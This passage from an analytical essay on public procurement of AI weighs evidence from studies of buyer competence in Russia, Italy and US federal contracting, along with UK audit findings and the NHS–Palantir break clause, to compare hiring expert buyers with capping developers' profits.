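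Officers and organisations together explained 39% of the variation in prices, with about half due to each. An earlier version of the study put the total at 60%, so the figure depends a good deal on the method. Spending would fall by an estimated 12% or so, around $10 billion a year, if the worst quarter of buyers became as effective as those at the 75th percentile. This estimate is a better guide to possible savings than the 39%, which measures only how much of the variation in prices buyers explain. Buyers who paid less also tended to have fewer delays, renegotiations and cost overruns, so they weren't just buying worse goods.

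Best and colleagues found that effective buyers set lower maximum prices and attracted more bidders. In 22% of cases, officials approved only one bidder, and the contract went ahead at the maximum price. A government buying AI could also end up with only one bidder if it wrote the specification around one model's features, because rival developers would be unable to bid even if their models could do the job.

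### What happened when Italy capped prices

The Italian study of medical devices compares skilled and unskilled buyers with and without a cap. Bucciol and colleagues examined 1,474 purchases by 131 hospitals and local health bodies in 2013. The devices were simple, with a median price of €0.32, yet the price of one type of 20 ml syringe ranged from €0.05 to €0.17.

Bucciol and colleagues estimated what each device cost to make and found that the identity of the buyer explained about two-thirds of the variation in the gap between price and cost. Larger buyers got better prices, as did those that spent more of their staff budget on non-medical employees, who presumably include the people who do the buying. Buyers that paid late paid higher prices, probably because suppliers charged for the wait. Some of what the study measures as competence therefore isn't expertise, since an expert negotiator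 can't do much about a hospital's slow accounts department.

Until 2 May 2013, the law set a maximum price for each type of device. A court then struck down the system, and buyers could again set their own maximum prices. The table covers 40 buyers that made purchases both before and after the ruling. It shows the study's logarithmic estimates as percentages.

| Buyers, by skill | Prices under the cap, compared with no cap |
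|---|---|
| Least skilled quarter | 33% lower |
| Second quarter | 14% lower, not statistically significant |
| Third quarter | 2% higher, not statistically significant |
| Most skilled quarter | 45% higher |

The average effect was close to zero. Bucciol and colleagues suggest that the legal maximum helped weak buyers, who would have set their own too high, but took some freedom away from skilled buyers, who would have set a lower one.

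Part of this pattern may be luck, because a buyer that happened to get low prices after the ruling would look skilled, and its earlier prices under the cap would look high by comparison. The fall for the least skilled buyers is only borderline significant. A comparison with off-patent drugs, whose price caps stayed in force, gave consistent results, which makes it less likely that prices were changing for an unrelated reason.

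The Italian rule capped prices, but a profit cap could have a similar effect. If the rules allow a profit of 10% of cost, a developer will probably ask for 10%, and a cautious official may agree because nobody can criticise a figure that the rules permit. An official who could have negotiated 6% would then get a worse deal.

The Russian study also found that a rule favouring domestic manufacturers helped the least effective buyers most. For part of each year, Russia paid winning bidders who offered foreign goods only 85% of their bid. Best and colleagues estimate that this saved 12% when the least effective quarter of buyers applied it, and 0.7% when the most effective quarter did. Some of the most effective buyers paid more under the rule.

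### Borrowing another buyer's expertise

A small agency doesn't necessarily need its own experts if it can see what an expert buyer pays. Italy created a central purchasing agency, Consip, in 2000, and its prices were public. Lotti and colleagues studied 3,794 purchases that public bodies made without using Consip. After Consip entered a market, those bodies paid 22% less on average for the same kind of product.

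Prices stayed lower even when Consip's agreement had expired and public bodies could no longer threaten to buy through the agency if a supplier charged too much. Lotti and colleagues conclude that buyers were mainly learning what a reasonable price looked like. The savings came mostly from less competent buyers and from more complicated products, such as laptops and projectors. Buyers could apparently already judge the price of simpler products such as paper.

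This is encouraging for AI because publishing prices is much easier than hiring an expert for every agency. But a published price helps only if the products are comparable, and buyers can't tell much about the cost of a finished task from the price of a token. Governments would have to publish what each task cost and how well the model performed it.

### Contracts for services

Few of the goods in these studies required buyers to judge quality in depth. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) covers services and construction, which are closer to AI in this respect. It examines 122,533 US federal contracts awarded by 96 bureaus from 2010 to 2015. Prices couldn't be compared because no two contracts were alike, so the study measures delays, cost overruns and the number of renegotiations.

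They measured competence with a government survey that asked employees to rate the overall quality of their unit's work. Simply comparing these ratings with contract results would be misleading, because the most competent agencies often take on the hardest projects. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the highest ratings, but their contracts ran over budget and behind schedule more than those of the Department of Justice, which had the lowest rating.

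To get around this problem, Decarolis and colleagues used the deaths of managers and of relatively young, well-paid office staff. Such deaths have nothing to do with how difficult a bureau's contracts are, but they make the bureau work less well. The researchers could therefore estimate how contracts suffer when competence falls for an unrelated reason. They found that an increase in competence of one standard deviation, a typical difference between bureaus, had these effects:

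- delays fell by 23%;
- cost overruns fell by 29%;
- renegotiations fell by 52%, or about 1.3 per contract.

If every bureau had been as competent as the one at the 90th percentile, a NASA research centre, cost overruns would have been $2.6 billion a year lower. Competence had a stronger effect in bureaus that awarded more complex contracts and under procedures that gave officials more discretion. Complexity and discretion are both more typical of a frontier AI purchase than of an order for syringes. Deaths among officials also did more damage during contract design than after signing, which suggests that expertise is most valuable before a contract is signed.

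The estimates assume that a death affects contracts only by making the bureau less competent. But a bureau that loses a manager may also fall behind because it is short-staffed, which any new hire would help with. When Decarolis and colleagues instead compared each bureau with itself over time, they found no significant effect. They attribute this to how little a bureau's competence changes from year to year. That explanation is plausible, but it means the result depends heavily on the evidence from deaths.

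The survey question is also about good work in general, not knowledge of the product. Cooperation between employees seemed to matter most. A bureau could have many AI specialists and still buy badly if its contract writers never speak to them.

### Judging the quality of an AI service

An AI buyer has to know how often a model is wrong and what its mistakes cost. Suppose two models can process an agency's case files, and each error takes $50 of staff time to correct.

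| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per file | $2 | $4 |
| Files with an error | 10% | 2% |
| Average cost of corrections per file | $5 | $1 |
| Full cost per file | $7 | $5 |

Model B costs the agency less overall, even though its price is twice that of the other model. The agency couldn't learn this from a profit cap or a table of what other agencies pay per token. It has to test both models on its own files, using staff who can tell a wrong answer from a right one. The need for such staff is easy to overlook because the people who know the files best are usually caseworkers, not AI specialists or procurement officials.

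None of the four studies of buyers' competence covers AI, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to it directly. The studies of standard goods are probably most relevant to ordinary chatbot subscriptions, which many agencies buy on similar terms. The American study is more relevant to a bundle of models, engineers and training like the one in the Pentagon's 2025 agreements. That study provides no evidence on whether competent bureaus paid lower initial prices or whether their suppliers made less profit.

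### Britain's shortage of digital buyers

British public bodies spend at least £14 billion a year on digital programmes and technology, according to the National Audit Office's *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025). The government has about 6,000 commercial staff and 28,000 people in digital and data roles, but very few people whose jobs combine commercial and digital work. Fifteen people manage its relationships with its 19 largest digital suppliers. The office that led on digital policy had four people working on digital purchasing.

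The auditors found no evidence that the government had formally assessed which digital buying skills it needed, or planned how to recruit people who had them. They describe several ways in which departments fail to use the expertise they already have:

- Commercial teams often buy technology without advice from digital specialists, who sometimes hear about a project only after someone has signed the contract.
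- Commercial teams may be reluctant to let specialists talk to suppliers beforehand about what is possible.
- When specialists add requirements that would make a system easier to maintain, commercial teams sometimes remove them and count this as a saving.
- Departments can put forward investment cases without a detailed check that the technology will work.
- Once a contract is in force, departments give too little attention to managing it.

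These problems fit the American finding about cooperation and show why a low price can be a bad sign. Dropping a requirement that data be easy to move would make an AI contract cheaper in its first year, but might make it much more expensive to leave in its third.

The National Audit Office looked at five large digital programmes. Together, their costs had risen by more than £3 billion, at least 26% above the original forecasts, and they were at least 29 years late. It says that departments' dealings with suppliers contributed to these failures, but doesn't estimate how much of the £3 billion better buyers would have saved. Some of the programmes might have gone wrong whoever the buyer was, since they included a new network for the emergency services and a major reform of welfare payments.

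More expert buyers would need to save only a small share of spending to cover their cost. A hundred specialists at £150,000 a year each would cost £15 million, about 0.1% of £14 billion. Recruiting them would be harder than paying them, because AI developers want many of the same people and can offer far more money.

The government already negotiates as a single customer with some large suppliers to get volume discounts. But it knows little about what its departments plan to buy, so it can't credibly promise future orders. Without that promise, a developer has little reason to cut its price.

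### Standard wording and shared clauses

An official who doesn't know which terms matter for AI is likely to reuse the wording of the last contract. A study of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate. These contracts could still be good, since a good office lease is also mostly boilerplate, but the other 23% needs to cover the ways in which AI differs from an ordinary purchase. For example, an agency needs to know what happens if the developer replaces the model halfway through the contract, or if a new version needs twice as many tokens for the same task.

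Experts can also write such terms once for all agencies. GSA had a draft AI clause in March 2026 and revised it by June. A common clause can give a small agency protections it wouldn't have thought to request, much as Consip's prices helped Italian buyers who didn't know what a projector should cost. But an agency still needs an expert to judge which model suits its files and whether its bill is reasonable. Tillipman's proposal that sellers commit to a later price, for instance, requires someone at the agency to estimate how much it will use by then.

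### The health service's break clause

A careful buyer will ask for a break clause, which lets the customer leave before the contract ends. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) has one in its contract with Palantir for the Federated Data Platform, a system that connects data held by different parts of the service. The NHS can use the clause in February 2027.

In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, urged the government to do so in *Rewiring the state* (2026). It wanted the health service to develop its own replacement or buy one from a British-owned company, and asked for a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* (2026). The committee was mainly worried about dependence on a few American companies and about access to data. It called Palantir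 the most concerning example, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"* (2026).

A break clause also affects the price, even if the customer stays. Let *A* be the yearly cost of the best alternative, *S* the one-off cost of switching to it and *n* the number of years the service will be needed. The current supplier can charge up to

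*A* + *S* / *n*

a year before the customer would save money by leaving.

Suppose an alternative costs £35 million a year, switching costs £80 million and the service will be needed for four more years. The current supplier can charge up to £55 million a year. If experts find a way to halve the cost of switching, that limit falls to £45 million. Their work could save £10 million a year without the customer changing supplier. A customer with no right to leave early wouldn't get this benefit until the contract ended.

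To bargain effectively, a government needs the supplier to believe it might leave. Publishing an exit plan can help, but if the plan includes an estimate that switching would cost £80 million, the supplier can learn roughly how much it can charge. The government might do better to publish the plan and keep the cost estimates private, though Parliament would then find it harder to judge whether leaving was worthwhile.

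If the plan appears at the end of December, the health service will have only about two months before the break date to replace a system that hospitals use. An expert buyer would have started planning when the contract was signed.

The committee can't force the government to act. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of government IT, told Computer Weekly he would be surprised if more than a handful of its recommendations became policy within a meaningful time. MPs also asked for a public dashboard of cloud contracts showing their value, break clauses and licensing terms. The dashboard would cost much less than replacing Palantir and could help departments learn from one another's contracts.

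### When there is only one acceptable supplier

Supporters of profit caps can accept all of this and still argue that expertise is useless against a monopoly. In March 2026 Britain's tax authority gave Amazon Web Services, the only bidder, a ten-year cloud contract worth £472 million. As with TransDigm's parts, knowing what the service costs doesn't give an official another supplier. The auditors' press release describes some technology suppliers as "bigger than government themselves", so the National Audit Office's ideal buyer might not have much bargaining power even with every department's orders combined.

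Experts are most useful before the government is left with only one supplier. They can write a requirement that several models could meet, keep data and software in formats that any of those models can use, and maintain test cases that let the agency try a new model in days instead of months. These measures reduce *S* in the formula above. Experts can also find cheaper alternatives, which reduces *A*.

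Buyers might keep a second supplier in regular use. Suppose an agency spends £50 million a year on a model and moves a tenth of the work, worth £5 million, to a rival that charges 20% more. This adds £1 million a year, which the agency recovers if the arrangement prevents the main supplier from raising its price by about 2.2% on the remaining £45 million of work. An agency with a small bill might reasonably decide that running two systems isn't worth the trouble.

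For frontier AI, the reply is fairly convincing at the moment because several developers sell models that can do most office work. Most agencies that end up with only one acceptable supplier will have caused this through their own choices about data, software and training. The reply is less convincing for cloud computing. Three companies provide over 60% of cloud services worldwide, and moving between them can be very disruptive, as the National Audit Office points out. An agency that can easily switch models may still depend on the cloud company that runs all of them.

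Expertise also comes too late for an agency that is already locked in to one developer, and it may not help with a model trained on classified data that no other developer can see. A profit cap is most useful in these cases, if the developer will accept it.

### The experts that a profit cap needs

A government that caps profits still has to hire experts to check the costs. Even the cost of running a model is easy to dispute.

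Suppose a group of chips costs $100 an hour and can process 20 million tokens an hour. If the chips are always busy, a million tokens cost $5. If they are busy half the time, the same tokens cost $10, and a profit cap of 10% of cost allows a price of $11 instead of $5.50. The developer may need the spare capacity to keep the service from slowing down when many agencies use it at once. Or it may have bought too many chips, or be using the spare hours for its own research and charging the government for them. An accountant could confirm that the chips cost $100 an hour, but judging how much idle time is reasonable takes someone who understands how developers run models.

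A court struck down Italy's price caps on medical devices partly because some categories grouped devices that were too different to share a price, mainly complex ones such as stents and artificial joints. Bucciol and colleagues note that a health agency later produced a more detailed list. An official defining categories of AI models would face the same difficulty and would have to revise the categories every few months.

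Clawbacks need similar skills, since officials have to reconstruct the developer's costs after the event. Their advantage over a cap is that the auditor can examine what happened instead of a forecast. But by then the developer's engineers may have moved on to other work.

Caps may still need fewer experts than negotiation does. Britain ran its profit limits on medicines with the equivalent of 8.5 full-time staff, whereas every agency that buys AI would need access to good negotiators. A written rule also stays in place when officials leave. In Russia, about half of buyers' effect on prices came from individual officers, so an organisation that loses a good one can expect to pay more. Government AI specialists are especially likely to leave for a developer, and may then represent it in the next negotiation.

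A central team could both check a developer's running costs on a locked-in defence contract and advise agencies that still have a choice of supplier. Checking the costs would teach the team how much idle capacity is normal and how quickly costs are falling, and it could use that knowledge in its advice. A developer would probably insist that its confidential figures stay out of negotiations with its rivals, but the team could still tell an agency that an offer was too high without disclosing them.
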